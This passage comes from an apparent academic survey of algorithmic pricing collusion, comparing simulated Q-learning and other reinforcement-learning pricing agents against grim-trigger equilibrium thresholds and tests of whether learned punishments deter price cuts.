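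Whether sellers using UCB experiment together depends on how noisy profits are. UCB chooses randomly only to break ties, so two sellers with similar histories will try the same prices at the same time. Long-run prices were indistinguishable from the Nash price when noise was high and from the monopoly price when noise was low. The sellers' prices ended within one cent of each other in 3 per cent of high-noise simulations and 69 per cent of low-noise ones. These algorithms do not discount future profits. If we treat that as a δ close to 1, the grim-trigger constraint holds at every level of noise and so cannot explain the difference.

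Hansen and colleagues also tested sellers that chose a random price 1 per cent of the time and otherwise the price with the highest average profit. These sellers charged the Nash price at every noise level, which seems to conflict with the cooperation that Banchio and Mantegazza found among agents that explore at random. The results may differ because the algorithms weight past results differently. A seller that averages all its past profits gives each new result little weight for a price it charges often and much more weight for a price it rarely charges. Its estimates for all prices then change at roughly similar speeds, which is when the coupling disappears.

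*Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) likewise finds that whether learners collude depends on randomness. In the long run, bandit learners that always keep some randomness never collude, those whose exploration fades sometimes do, and those using deterministic UCB always do. Adding a little randomness to how UCB breaks ties may not prevent collusion.

### Whether the cooperation lasts

Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that cooperation among Q-learners without memory is temporary. Their proof covers the prisoner's dilemma and markets where the lowest-priced firm gets all the customers. They first show that without exploration, agents can settle permanently on any price that both charge, as in the simulations of Asker and colleagues. They then ask which of these outcomes last if both agents keep exploring, but very rarely.

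If both agents charge the lowest price and have accurate estimates, a single experiment cannot move them away from it, because the agent that experiments loses its customers and returns to the lowest price. Leaving this Nash state requires at least two simultaneous experiments, which have a probability of order ε². A single experiment, which has a probability of order ε, can move the agents away from any other resting point. As ε approaches zero, the agents should therefore spend almost all their time at the Nash price, provided that single experiments eventually take them there.

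That last step is difficult to prove because price wars often end with both agents returning to a higher price, so prices might cycle. Xu and Zhao show that the agents' estimates need not cycle. An agent abandons its favourite price only after its estimate for that price falls below its estimate for another. Each price war can therefore leave an agent with lower estimates for the low prices it tried, as long as it does not experiment with them again. Xu and Zhao construct a sequence in which only one agent experiments. The other agent's inflated estimates gradually fall until the lowest price looks best to it whatever its rival does, and the rival then moves to the lowest price too.

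In practice both agents experiment, which can undo progress towards the Nash state. When an agent tries an unprofitable price, the update adds δ times its highest estimate to the payoff, which can raise the estimate for that price again. Xu and Zhao compare the process to a random walk towards the Nash state. The expected time to reach it grows in proportion to the distance if steps forward are more likely than steps back, and exponentially if steps back are more likely.

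Xu and Zhao measure time in units of 1/ε rounds, the average gap between one agent's experiments. In their market with 100 prices, when both agents explored at random, the median time across combinations of learning parameters was about 1,700 units. The slowest combination to finish averaged 6.1 billion units, and a further 7 per cent of combinations did not finish within the computing limit. When only one agent explored, the median was similar, at 2,100 units, but the slowest combination averaged 140,000. Xu and Zhao use this result to explain why, in earlier simulations by Lambin, prices became competitive when a new firm that was still exploring entered a market whose existing firm had stopped exploring.

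High discount factors make the process far slower. With α = 0.15, the relationships that Xu and Zhao fitted to their simulations imply about 600 units at δ = 0.5, several hundred thousand at δ = 0.8 and more than 10³⁰ at δ = 0.95. The last figure extrapolates far beyond anything they simulated.

Xu and Zhao also repeated Banchio and Mantegazza's experiment with other parameters, keeping δ at 0.99. When they cut the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.00001 with α = 0.05, the agents cooperated only from about g = 1.6. Cutting α to 0.005 as well raised this threshold to about g = 1.8. At this discount factor, the grim-trigger constraint holds from g = 1.005, so it was satisfied in almost all the games where the agents defected. Banchio and Mantegazza's theory fails here too, because it predicts that less exploration makes cooperation more common.

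The two theories use different approximations. Banchio and Mantegazza let the learning rate approach zero while exploration continues at a fixed rate. Two agents that start with equal estimates then always keep them equal. Xu and Zhao keep the learning rate fixed and let exploration approach zero. Individual exploratory moves can then make the agents' estimates diverge, and if the divergence leads both to defect, they rarely return to cooperation. Their theorem does not show that cooperation disappears when agents explore 10 per cent of the time, and the cycles that Banchio and Mantegazza observed could continue indefinitely at that rate.

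Xu and Zhao also find that δ matters even though these agents cannot punish. Cutting δ from 0.99 to 0.01, with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, substantially reduced cooperation for g up to 1.6. A higher δ slows the decay of cooperation because it gives more weight to the highest estimate in every update. Kasberger and colleagues' hypothesis that cooperation rises with δ and R can therefore hold among agents that cannot threaten each other, so finding this pattern does not show that patience makes a threat effective.

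Cooperation that is temporary in theory may last longer than the software stays in use. In the simulations with ε = 0.00001 and α = 0.05, Xu and Zhao measured cooperation over the last fifth of a billion rounds. At one price change a minute, a billion rounds would take about 1,900 years. A firm would replace its software, or its costs and customers would change, long before then. In separate runs with α = 0.005, which measured how long cooperation takes to decay, play eventually reached mutual defection even at g = 1.87, where defecting on a cooperator raises the payoff only from 3.74 to 3.87.

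The decay also requires agents to keep exploring. If exploration ends while they are still cooperating, as it can in most pricing studies, they go on cooperating. How they explore matters too. Xu and Zhao's theorem covers agents that try some actions more often than others, but only if the probability of trying each action falls in proportion to ε as exploration fades. Under Boltzmann exploration, this probability falls faster the further an action's estimated value is below the best one, so an agent that has badly underestimated defection will almost never test it. Dolgopolov studies the long-run outcome in the prisoner's dilemma as experimentation dies out, and Xu and Zhao report that, in his results, mutual cooperation can be that outcome under Boltzmann exploration for some parameters. His analysis sets δ to zero, so patience cannot explain that cooperation.

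## Price-setting learners compared with the threshold of their own market

The pricing agents that Calvano and colleagues trained remember both firms' last prices, so unlike memoryless agents they could learn to punish a price cut. The demand formula for their market is published, so we can calculate how patient firms must be for grim trigger to sustain any given price. Most of the experiments used a discount factor of 0.95, which made the agents far more patient than grim trigger required. Their profits still varied widely with the number of firms, the timing of price changes and the learning algorithm.

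### The thresholds of the standard test market

In this market, firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a is the quality of both products, μ measures how different the products seem to buyers, and a₀ sets the appeal of buying neither. Calvano and colleagues set the unit cost to 1, a = 2, μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0, which makes the last term equal 1.

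When both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.925, the other two terms are each e^0.3 = 1.350. Each firm sells 1.350/3.700 = 0.3649 units and earns 0.925 × 0.3649 = 0.3375.

A firm's most profitable price p against a given rival price satisfies p − 1 = μ/(1 − q), where q is the amount the firm sells. Multiplying both sides by 1 − q shows that its profit is then its margin minus μ. Against a rival charging 1.925, the best price is 1.6617, which earns 0.6617 − 0.25 = 0.4117. At the static Nash price of 1.4729 both firms are already responding as well as they can, so the same rule gives a profit of 0.2229. The grim-trigger threshold for the monopoly price is therefore

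(0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229) = 0.0742/0.1888 = 0.39

Calvano and colleagues report about 40 per cent. The same calculation for lower target prices gives much lower thresholds:

| Target price | Profit per firm | Profit gain (%) | Best price cut | Profit from the cut | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.2725 | 43 | 1.528 | 0.2777 | 0.10 |
| 1.70 | 0.3042 | 71 | 1.571 | 0.3214 | 0.17 |
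| 1.80 | 0.3266 | 91 | 1.614 | 0.3636 | 0.26 |
| 1.925 | 0.3375 | 100 | 1.662 | 0.4117 | 0.39 |

A price of 1.70 is halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, but it gives firms 71 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion. To sustain that price, they need a discount factor of only (0.3214 − 0.3042)/(0.3214 − 0.2229) = 0.17.

The threshold depends on which price cuts are available. If a firm could only drop from 1.925 to the Nash price, it would earn 0.368 from the cut and the threshold would be 0.21. Reducing this market to a two-price prisoner's dilemma would therefore roughly halve the discount factor that seems necessary to sustain the monopoly price.

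### Profit as the discount factor falls

The agents choose from 15 equally spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. Calvano and colleagues first held δ at 0.95 and varied the other two settings over a grid of 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 and 100 speeds at which exploration fades. They ran 1,000 sessions at every point on the grid. Through random choices alone, an agent visits each entry in its table about 4 times on average when exploration fades fastest and about 450 times when it fades slowest.

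The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent across this grid, whereas extra exploration could eliminate most of the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Kasberger and colleagues. The pricing agents also reached more uniform results. At the grid point that Calvano and colleagues study most closely, the mean gain was 85 per cent, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, while pairs in the prisoner's dilemma mostly ended near full cooperation or none. With 15 prices, agents can settle on a partly collusive price. Prices became constant in 64 per cent of sessions and cycled in the rest, usually over two rounds. Both firms charged the same constant price in only 28 per cent of sessions.

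Calvano and colleagues then lowered δ at that grid point. The profit gain fell smoothly from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent at δ = 0.35. Grim trigger could still sustain a price of about 1.89 at that discount factor, and so a profit gain of 99 per cent. The measured 16 per cent is only slightly above the 12 per cent that rounding up the Nash price would produce.

Most of the fall in profit therefore happened where the constraint predicts almost no change. The highest profit gain that grim trigger can sustain stays at 100 per cent until δ drops to 0.39, is still 91 per cent at 0.26, and falls below 16 per cent only when δ is about 0.03. Measured profits were below this limit at every δ except those close to zero. Agents at δ = 0.95 earned 85 per cent of the available gain, which grim trigger could sustain at a δ of only 0.23.

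As δ fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly, although less patient firms should find collusion harder. Calvano and colleagues suspect faster learning is the cause, since lowering δ also gives new payoffs more weight. With a learning rate of 0.15, that weight is about 10 per cent at δ = 0.35 and 15 per cent at δ = 0.

The same side effect might account for part of the earlier fall in profit. If so, impatience explains less of the fall than it seems to. The grid of learning rates cannot settle this, because even its highest rate, 0.25, gives new payoffs a weight of only 1.25 per cent at δ = 0.95, far below the weights for agents with low discount factors.

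Profit also fell as δ came very close to 1, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a known weakness of Q-learning. Firms that reprice frequently have discount factors very close to 1, so the experiments provide little evidence about the levels of patience most realistic for them. Even δ = 0.95 is unrealistically low if a round lasts an hour, because an agent would then value a profit made 24 hours later at only 29 per cent of the same profit made now.

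The theory correctly predicted low profits for agents that cared only about current profit and for agents with no memory. In the market of Asker and colleagues, however, memoryless agents charged close to the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues infer that their agents price competitively when competition is the only equilibrium, and that the high prices in their other cases must come from more sophisticated strategies. To support the second inference, they forced one agent to cut its price and observed a temporary price war.

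### More firms and less stable markets

The profit gain fell from 85 per cent with two firms to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. With the other parameters unchanged, the grim-trigger threshold for the monopoly price rises from 0.39 to 0.49 and then to 0.56. The rising threshold is consistent with the falling profit gain, but all three thresholds are far below the discount factor of 0.95, so the condition gives no reason for profit to fall.

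Some of the decline occurs because learning is harder with more firms. Each agent's table grows from 3,375 entries with two firms to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four, while the exploration schedule stays the same, so agents try each entry much less often. When Calvano and colleagues gave three firms more exploration and a lower learning rate, the profit gain recovered about half of what it had lost, rising to nearly 75 per cent.

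Other changes to the market also lowered profits at δ = 0.95:

- When one firm's unit cost fell to a quarter of its rival's, the profit gain dropped to 71 per cent. The less efficient firm received more than its share of the gain.
- Random shifts in demand lowered the gain to 80 per cent when they were moderate and 70 per cent when they were larger.
- When an additional firm entered and left at random, the gain fell below 60 per cent. This was the most damaging change, even though the firm stayed for an average of at least 1,000 rounds each time.
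- When the products were identical, the gain remained above 77 per cent, although the grim-trigger threshold is higher for such products, at 0.5.

Profit gains also depended on the starting values in the agents' tables. They were lowest, though still above 70 per cent, when those values were based on a rival charging the Nash price or playing grim trigger. Agents that began with very high values for every price, which made them try many prices without random exploration, learned to collude almost perfectly.

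### Firms that change prices at different times

In most simulations both firms set their prices at the same time, but the Q-learning agents in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) take turns. Each firm keeps its price for two periods and responds only to its rival's current price.

Taking turns does not change the grim-trigger threshold in the two-price game, because a firm that undercuts still earns T until its rival's next move and P from then on. The agents, however, often reached collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from, and increasingly settled into Edgeworth cycles as the number of prices grew. In these cycles, firms undercut each other in small steps until one raises its price sharply and the process starts again. Average prices in the agents' cycles were still above the competitive level.

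Real firms rarely change prices in strict turns. In Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, each firm changes its price at random moments, and its rival changes price at the same moment with probability q, so the firms always move together when q = 1 and move independently when q = 0. The market is the one Calvano and colleagues used.

For agents with no memory, moving independently brought profits down to roughly the competitive level. The spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza described requires both agents to return to high prices in the same round, and independent moves interrupt this. If only one agent can move, it raises its price while its rival's is still low, earns little and learns to avoid high prices. Conjeaud and colleagues demonstrated this by training two agents with q = 1 and then switching to q = 0. The agents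 had been alternating between cooperation and defection, but after the switch they mostly defected.

Among agents that could respond to their rival, the effect of q depended on what they observed. Agents that saw the rival's current price earned high profits even at q = 0 and reacted to price cuts in a consistent pattern. Agents that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update needed a high q to collude, and at low q they earned barely more than untrained agents. Conjeaud and colleagues ran each of these experiments only ten times per value of q, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between the two kinds of agent is large.

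The grim-trigger constraint would not lead us to expect this contrast. If a rival takes k rounds to respond to a price cut, the firm that made the cut earns T for k rounds, and cooperation can be an equilibrium when

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With a threshold of 0.39 and δ = 0.95, this holds for delays of up to 18 rounds. Two firms that update equally often but independently will usually respond much sooner, so the threat of punishment would still be strong enough to deter a price cut. But agents that see only averages seem unable to learn about the threat.

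Conjeaud and colleagues note that Western Australia has required petrol stations to change prices simultaneously, once a day, since 2001, and that most academic studies find higher prices and tacit collusion there. Germany also publishes petrol prices but lets stations change them at any time, and its policy appears to have increased competition. The two markets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of timing.

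### Learning with neural networks

Q-learning is slow because it updates one table entry at a time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a faster algorithm in the same market: soft actor-critic, which uses one neural network to estimate the value of each price and another to choose prices. A result at one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices, and the agent learns where to explore instead of following a fixed schedule.

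These agents have no discount factor and maximise average profit per round, which weights distant profits the same as present ones. Frick chose this approach partly because the discount factors that Q-learning can handle are unrealistic for short periods. With δ = 0.99 per half-hour, a profit one year away would be worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ of the same profit today.

Agents this patient meet every grim-trigger threshold below 1, but they earned less than the Q-learners. After 50,000 rounds, the average profit gain over 100 runs was about 30 per cent, and individual runs ranged from 10 to 60 per cent. Choosing prices at random would produce a gain of about 40 per cent, because most allowed prices are above the Nash price, so the profits alone do not show that the agents had learned to collude. Frick's stronger evidence of collusion is that 36 per cent of the price cuts tested at the end of training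 were unprofitable.

With three firms, the average gain was about 25 per cent. Four firms earned even less and needed about 100,000 rounds to develop punishments that deterred a sizeable share of price cuts.

The choice of algorithm had a larger effect than the number of firms. Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another common method for training neural networks. It reached high prices fastest, with profit gains above 80 per cent in about 5,000 rounds. Those agents charged high prices whatever their rival did, so they lacked the punishment that deters undercutting in the constraint.

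Learning remains slow by commercial standards. At one price change an hour, 50,000 rounds would take nearly six years.

### Whether firms would choose these settings

In most of these experiments, a researcher gives every firm the same algorithm with the same settings. A company choosing its own software would want the most profitable settings and would have to pay for the learning period. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective, and that the published results depend on competitors committing to the same algorithm.

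*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of settings as a game in its own right. Two firms sell identical products at whole-number prices from 0 to 6. Each firm picks a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for its Q-learning agent, with ten options for each. The researchers simulated each of the one million combinations 40 times. Each firm's payoff was its average profit over 40,000 rounds, including losses made while learning.

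In the only equilibrium, where neither firm could gain by changing its settings, both firms chose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. With these settings, prices were erratic and only slightly above the competitive level.

The discount factor, δ, is the most revealing of these choices. Total demand in this market is 6 minus the lower price, and production costs nothing, so the monopoly price is 3. Each firm earns 4.5 at that price, 8 if it alone cuts to 2, and 2.5 if both charge the competitive price of 1. Grim trigger therefore sustains the monopoly price only if δ is at least (8 − 4.5)/(8 − 2.5) ≈ 0.64. Even if the firms punished a cut by charging nothing forever, δ would have to be at least 0.44. Each firm weights all 40,000 rounds equally, yet does best by giving its agent a δ too low to sustain the monopoly price, so we cannot infer an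 agent's δ from its owner's patience.

Carissimo and colleagues conclude that highly collusive outcomes require designers to coordinate their settings. They also argue that a profit-seeking firm would not choose exploration that fades over time, as in the experiments of Calvano and colleagues. However, their game offered only constant exploration rates, so no firm could choose one that fades. They also ran only 40,000 rounds, while Q-learners typically need hundreds of thousands to settle on high prices. A firm that expected its software to run for longer might choose differently.

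Competition between designers can also favour high prices, at least for a time. In Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, two firms play a two-price prisoner's dilemma through agents that cannot respond to past prices. Each agent charges the high price with some probability, which it adjusts in whichever direction increases its current profit. If y is the probability that the rival charges the high price, the agent's own probability falls at the rate

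½ × learning rate × [y(T − R) + (1 − y)(P − S)]

The expression in square brackets is the expected gain from charging the low price. It is always positive, so both agents eventually charge the low price whatever their learning rates. The firms choose those rates once, at the start, to maximise their total discounted profit along the way.

If T − R is at least as large as P − S, a firm always does better by learning faster. It reaches the low price sooner, which lets it exploit its rival for longer and also slows the rival's adjustment. If T − R is smaller than P − S, moving to the low price gives the rival more reason to follow, so a firm may prefer to learn slowly. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that, under a further condition on the payoffs, there are starting points from which both firms choose a limited learning rate in equilibrium.

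In their example, T = 9, R = 8, P = −1 and S = −3, the discount rate is 1 per unit of time, and both agents start with a 90 per cent probability of charging the high price. Both firms then choose a learning rate of about 0.48. At that rate, the formula implies that the high price disappears after about 2.5 units of time. Only 8 per cent of the weight in the firms' discounted profits falls after that point, so the move to competitive prices costs them little.

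A small T − R encourages slow learning and also makes the grim-trigger constraint easier to satisfy. In the prisoner's dilemma that Kasberger and colleagues used, P − S is 13, while T − R is 18 when R = 32, 10 when R = 40 and 2 when R = 48. Slow learning could therefore be profitable only in the two games with the lower thresholds. Patience also helps sustain high prices in both cases, though slow learning requires no threat of punishment. The equilibrium learning rate is proportional to the discount rate, so firms with half the discount rate choose agents that learn half as fast, and high prices last twice as long.

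### People and algorithms in the same market

Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* compares Q-learning agents with people in a simple market. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is no more than 4. Sellers have no costs and choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The competitive benchmark is a price of 1 and the monopoly price is 4. The agents have a discount factor of 0.95, and the people's games continue after each round with a probability of 95 per cent.

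With two firms, each earns 120 at the monopoly price, 180 if it undercuts to 3, and 30 at the competitive price. The grim-trigger threshold is therefore (180 − 120)/(180 − 30) = 0.40. With three firms, the corresponding profits are 80, 180 and 20, which raise the threshold to 0.625. The discount factors for both people and algorithms are well above these thresholds.

| Sellers | Threshold | Average market price |
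|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.40 | 2.48 |
| One person and one algorithm | 0.40 | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 0.40 | 3.97 |
| Three people | 0.625 | 1.86 |
| Two people and one algorithm | 0.625 | 1.32 |
| One person and two algorithms | 0.625 | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 0.625 | 2.26 |

Two algorithms charged almost the full monopoly price, well above what people charged. With three firms, most of this gap disappeared. Groups of three people also raised their average price with practice, from 1.57 in their first game to 2.40 in their third, when they matched the algorithms.

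These algorithms had favourable settings, because Werner searched 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule for the agents that earned high profits and responded well to their rivals. Across all the combinations tested, 53 per cent of agents in three-firm markets learned to charge the competitive price, even though δ was far above the threshold. Almost none did so in two-firm markets.

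In the mixed markets, people faced a frozen policy that resembles win-stay, lose-shift. It charges 4 if all firms charged 4 or all charged 1 in the previous round, and 1 otherwise. One round of punishment deters a price cut in a two-firm market when δ is at least (180 − 120)/(120 − 30) = 0.67, so a patient person should have cooperated. But people responded in many different ways, and prices did not differ significantly from those in markets with two people.

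In a three-firm market, the same calculation gives (180 − 80)/(80 − 20) = 1.67, so one round of punishment cannot deter a price cut at any discount factor. A person facing two of these algorithms could charge 3, then 1, and repeat, earning an average of 100 per round instead of the 80 from cooperating. Prices were lowest when two people faced one algorithm, possibly because, after any disagreement, the algorithm returned to the high price only if both people happened to charge 1 in the same round as it did.

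## Tests of whether the learned punishment deters

The grim-trigger constraint explains a high price only if a firm that cut its price would provoke a response that made the cut unprofitable. Most of the pricing agents in the previous section were patient enough to satisfy the constraint, but they may not have learned such a response. To test whether they did, researchers freeze the learned policies, change one agent's price or replace its opponent, and record what happens.

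### After a forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues let 1,000 pairs of agents settle on their long-run prices. They then forced one agent in each pair to undercut the other for one round, at its most profitable price for that round, and let both return to their learned policies. Economists call the resulting path of prices an impulse response.

After one agent was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its own in the next round. Both prices then rose gradually, usually reaching their earlier level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically costing the agent 3 or 4 per cent of its discounted profit. When both agents had settled at a price of 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small.

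No agent played grim trigger, which is as vulnerable to random price cuts here as it is to random defections in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents instead learned milder, temporary punishments, and average prices stayed well above the static Nash level.

Calvano and colleagues think the agents' response is a punishment and not a mechanical return to a resting point, because after a small forced price cut both agents cut further in the next round before prices recovered. They also found that profits were higher at the learning and exploration settings where the rival responded more harshly, with a correlation of 0.76.

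*Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls such strategies genuinely collusive. Collusion is spurious when high prices last only because the agents have not learned that undercutting would be profitable, as with the memoryless agents of Asker and colleagues. The paper attributes the difference to how agents explore. Agents that try prices at random learn genuine collusion, whereas Asker and colleagues' agents moved through the available prices mechanically because their starting estimates were high.

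*Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives theoretical conditions under which Q-learning agents settle on high prices and never punish, and others under which they punish as in grim trigger. Without punishment, the high price is an equilibrium only if the firms would also charge it if they played only once.

According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the 2023 paper bases its classification on impulse responses and on the fact that profits depend on the discount factor δ. The second is weak evidence because Xu and Zhao found that δ also affects cooperation among agents that cannot punish. The classification therefore depends mainly on the impulse responses.

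### Learned policies as a penal code

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, model the learned policies as one of Abreu's penal codes, with a plan for normal play and one punishment for each player. Under such a code, a rival's behaviour must depend on whether the agent has just departed from the plan. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that the rival's action probabilities in the two cases must differ by at least

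(1 − δ) × (discounted loss from punishment) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

The difference ranges from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap. In the two-price game with R = 40, grim trigger lowers the offender's payoff by 15 per round and payoffs run from 12 to 50, so the minimum difference is 15/38, or 0.39.

Sivachandran and Paleja then trained agents with a penalty proportional to this difference. When they forced one agent to cut its price, a rival trained with the penalty did not react. An ordinary rival cut its price too, and then both prices recovered. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly. To bring profits close to the static Nash level, they also had to train the agents on invented experiences in which an agent undercut its rival and met no retaliation.

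The effect of the penalty suggests that retaliation helps keep prices high, but that some of the collusion can survive without it. We can't tell from the invented experiences which account is right, because they would lower prices both among agents that expect retaliation and among agents that have never learned how much undercutting earns.

Sivachandran and Paleja present the penal code as a modelling assumption, not an established property of Q-learners. The assumption is demanding because a penal code must be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and Calvano and colleagues found that their agents very rarely played one.

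### Why a longer deviation can pay when a single cut does not

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first reproduced the forced-cut result with 1,024 pairs of agents, each pair trained for two million rounds. After one agent was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier prices or price cycle, taking 4.7 rounds on average. The cut raised the agent's profit by 0.035 immediately but reduced its later discounted profit by 0.208. It was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 per cent.

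This test covers only a cut that lasts one round, after which the agent returns to its learned policy. A two-price example shows why a longer deviation might still pay. Take T = 50, R = 32, P = 25, S = 12 and δ = 0.95, and suppose the rival plays win-stay, lose-shift. The agent's policy is to charge the low price only if its rival undercut it in the previous round. Both charge the high price until we force the agent to cut:

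| Round | Agent's price | Rival's price | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low (forced) | high | 50 |
| 2 | high | low | 12 |
| 3 | low | low | 25 |
| 4 onwards | high | high | 32 |

This looks like a punishment followed by forgiveness. With a single price cut, the agent earns a discounted 84.0 over the first three rounds, less than the 91.3 from holding its price, because it raises its price in round 2 while its rival is still charging the low one. But if the agent charged the low price in every round, its rival would alternate between high and low, and the agent would earn 50 and 25 in turn. Its discounted total would be 756, 18 per cent more than the 640 from cooperating.

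To find the most profitable deviation with 15 prices, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso hold the rival's policy fixed. If s is the last pair of prices and f(s) is the price the rival will charge next, the most the agent can earn from then on is

V(s) = max over p of [π(p, f(s)) + δV(p, f(s))]

Here p is the agent's own price, π is its profit in the current round, and (p, f(s)) is the next state. With 225 states, a computer can solve this exactly. The solution accounts for all the rival's reactions and lets the agent keep deviating for as long as that is profitable.

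The best plan earned an average of 17.5 per cent more than the agents' settled play (median 16.2 per cent). Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair. When both firms charge the average price of 1.775, each earns about 0.32 per round. A gain of 17.5 per cent would raise that to 0.38, more than a firm's half of the monopoly profit (0.34). A firm can earn that much only by exploiting a rival that goes on charging high prices.

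Calvano and colleagues had run their own best-response check and got a much more favourable result. About half of their pairs were in equilibrium at their settled prices, and agents there gave up only 0.2 per cent of the available profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the 0.2 per cent as the gain from improving one decision and then returning to the learned policy.

If so, both results can be right. Under the one-shot deviation principle, no plan of departures is profitable if no single departure is profitable in any state. But the agents' policies had to pass the check only in the states they reached at their settled prices. When Calvano and colleagues included all 225 states, the average loss rose to 1.8 per cent. Small improvements also add up over a long plan. At δ = 0.95 the weights on all rounds sum to 20, so decisions that each raise discounted profit by an average of 0.9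 per cent would together produce a gain of about 17.5 per cent.

Incomplete training explains part of the gain. In their main experiment, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million rounds whether or not the policies had settled, and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 rounds. They then trained five more pairs without restarts until the policies were stable. The one-round cut was unprofitable in all five pairs, and the best plan gained 10.4 per cent on average. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say larger samples would be desirable. They limit their conclusions to tabular Q-learning in this one market at δ = 0.95, and leave open whether neural networks learn punishments that deter.

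They also do not claim that retaliation has no effect, since it may still stabilise prices against one-round cuts. Random exploration mostly produces these cuts, in which an agent tries one price and then returns to its policy. Retaliation could therefore keep a Q-learner from abandoning high prices during training, yet fail to deter a rival that could calculate the best plan, which is the kind of rival the grim-trigger constraint assumes.

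Some policies also withstand a best-responding rival better than the average suggests. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, trained 1,000 Q-learning policies and calculated the best response to each. Against one group, which they call robustly colluding, a best-responding rival also does well by keeping prices high. Other policies had colluded just as successfully with their training partners, but a best-responding rival could exploit them.

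### Responses to price rises and unfamiliar rivals

If the rival's response exists to deter undercutting, we might expect it to follow price cuts but not price rises. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off aggressive price wars. Some agents settled on outcomes worse than static Nash and punished departures from them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed the result for price rises by forcing one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as they had after a cut.

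This behaviour would be strange in a human cartel, but it doesn't rule out deterrence. Abreu's penal codes punish any departure by a single player, upwards or downwards, and Epivent and Lambin accept that the agents' behaviour could be part of an equilibrium.

The return to high prices is also less informative than it looks. Two frozen policies determine the next pair of prices from the last pair, and there are only 225 possible pairs, so play must eventually repeat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced every starting point and found that in 914 pairs of agents (89 per cent), all 225 led to the same final prices or cycle, so prices in those markets will recover from any disturbance. Even pairs with randomly filled tables returned to their starting prices 70 per cent of the time, though they took 14 rounds on average, compared with 5 for trained agents.

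Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar figure, 92 per cent, as evidence that agents systematically restart cooperation. That figure, like a universal return to cooperation, is consistent with both real deterrence and its absence. In the two-price game, two agents playing win-stay, lose-shift return to mutual cooperation from all four states. With R = 40 and δ = 0.95, their strategies are also an equilibrium in which the threat of punishment makes undercutting unprofitable.

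Lopes de Moraes and De Losso credit den Boer and colleagues with showing that strategies that are neither an equilibrium nor a system of rewards and punishments can produce the whole pattern of price cut, retaliation and recovery. Den Boer and colleagues concluded that a proper test must check every possible deviation by one agent, and they did this for a market with two prices. Listing all the strategies is impossible with 15 prices, but the best-response calculation doesn't require it. *Artificial Collusion*, the later version of den Boer and colleagues' paper, argues that Q-learning often fails to meet the conditions for autonomous collusion that would pose a cartel risk in practice.

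A price cut can also reduce an agent's later profit without any reaction from its rival. Courthoud's *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) shows that algorithms can learn rewards and punishments that don't depend on the rival's actions, which he calls self-punishment. An authority that checked only whether pricing software uses competitors' prices could miss this. Lambin argues that simultaneous learning causes the high prices and that the apparent punishments are spurious.

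Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested whether another player's threat of punishment would deter trained agents. They paired each agent with a scripted grim-trigger player and started both at a cooperative price, because a random starting price could have triggered the punishment immediately. Within four rounds, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77 per cent) had undercut the grim-trigger player, and they never returned to cooperation. In the five-pair rerun, four of the five agents tested did the same.

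However, the agents had never met a grim-trigger player in training, so they could not have learned what it would do. The test shows that they have no general ability to recognise a threat, but they might still respond to threats from their own partners. Their table is large enough to hold a punishing policy, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two by hand, one forgiving and one permanent, that fitted into a table of the same size.

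### Finer price grids

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that exploration fades before the agents have learned much about prices away from their usual path. A finer price grid should make this worse by spreading the same experience over more states. They kept training at two million rounds and increased the number of prices:

| Number of prices | Price-based index | Average updates per table entry |
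|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.64 | 593 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

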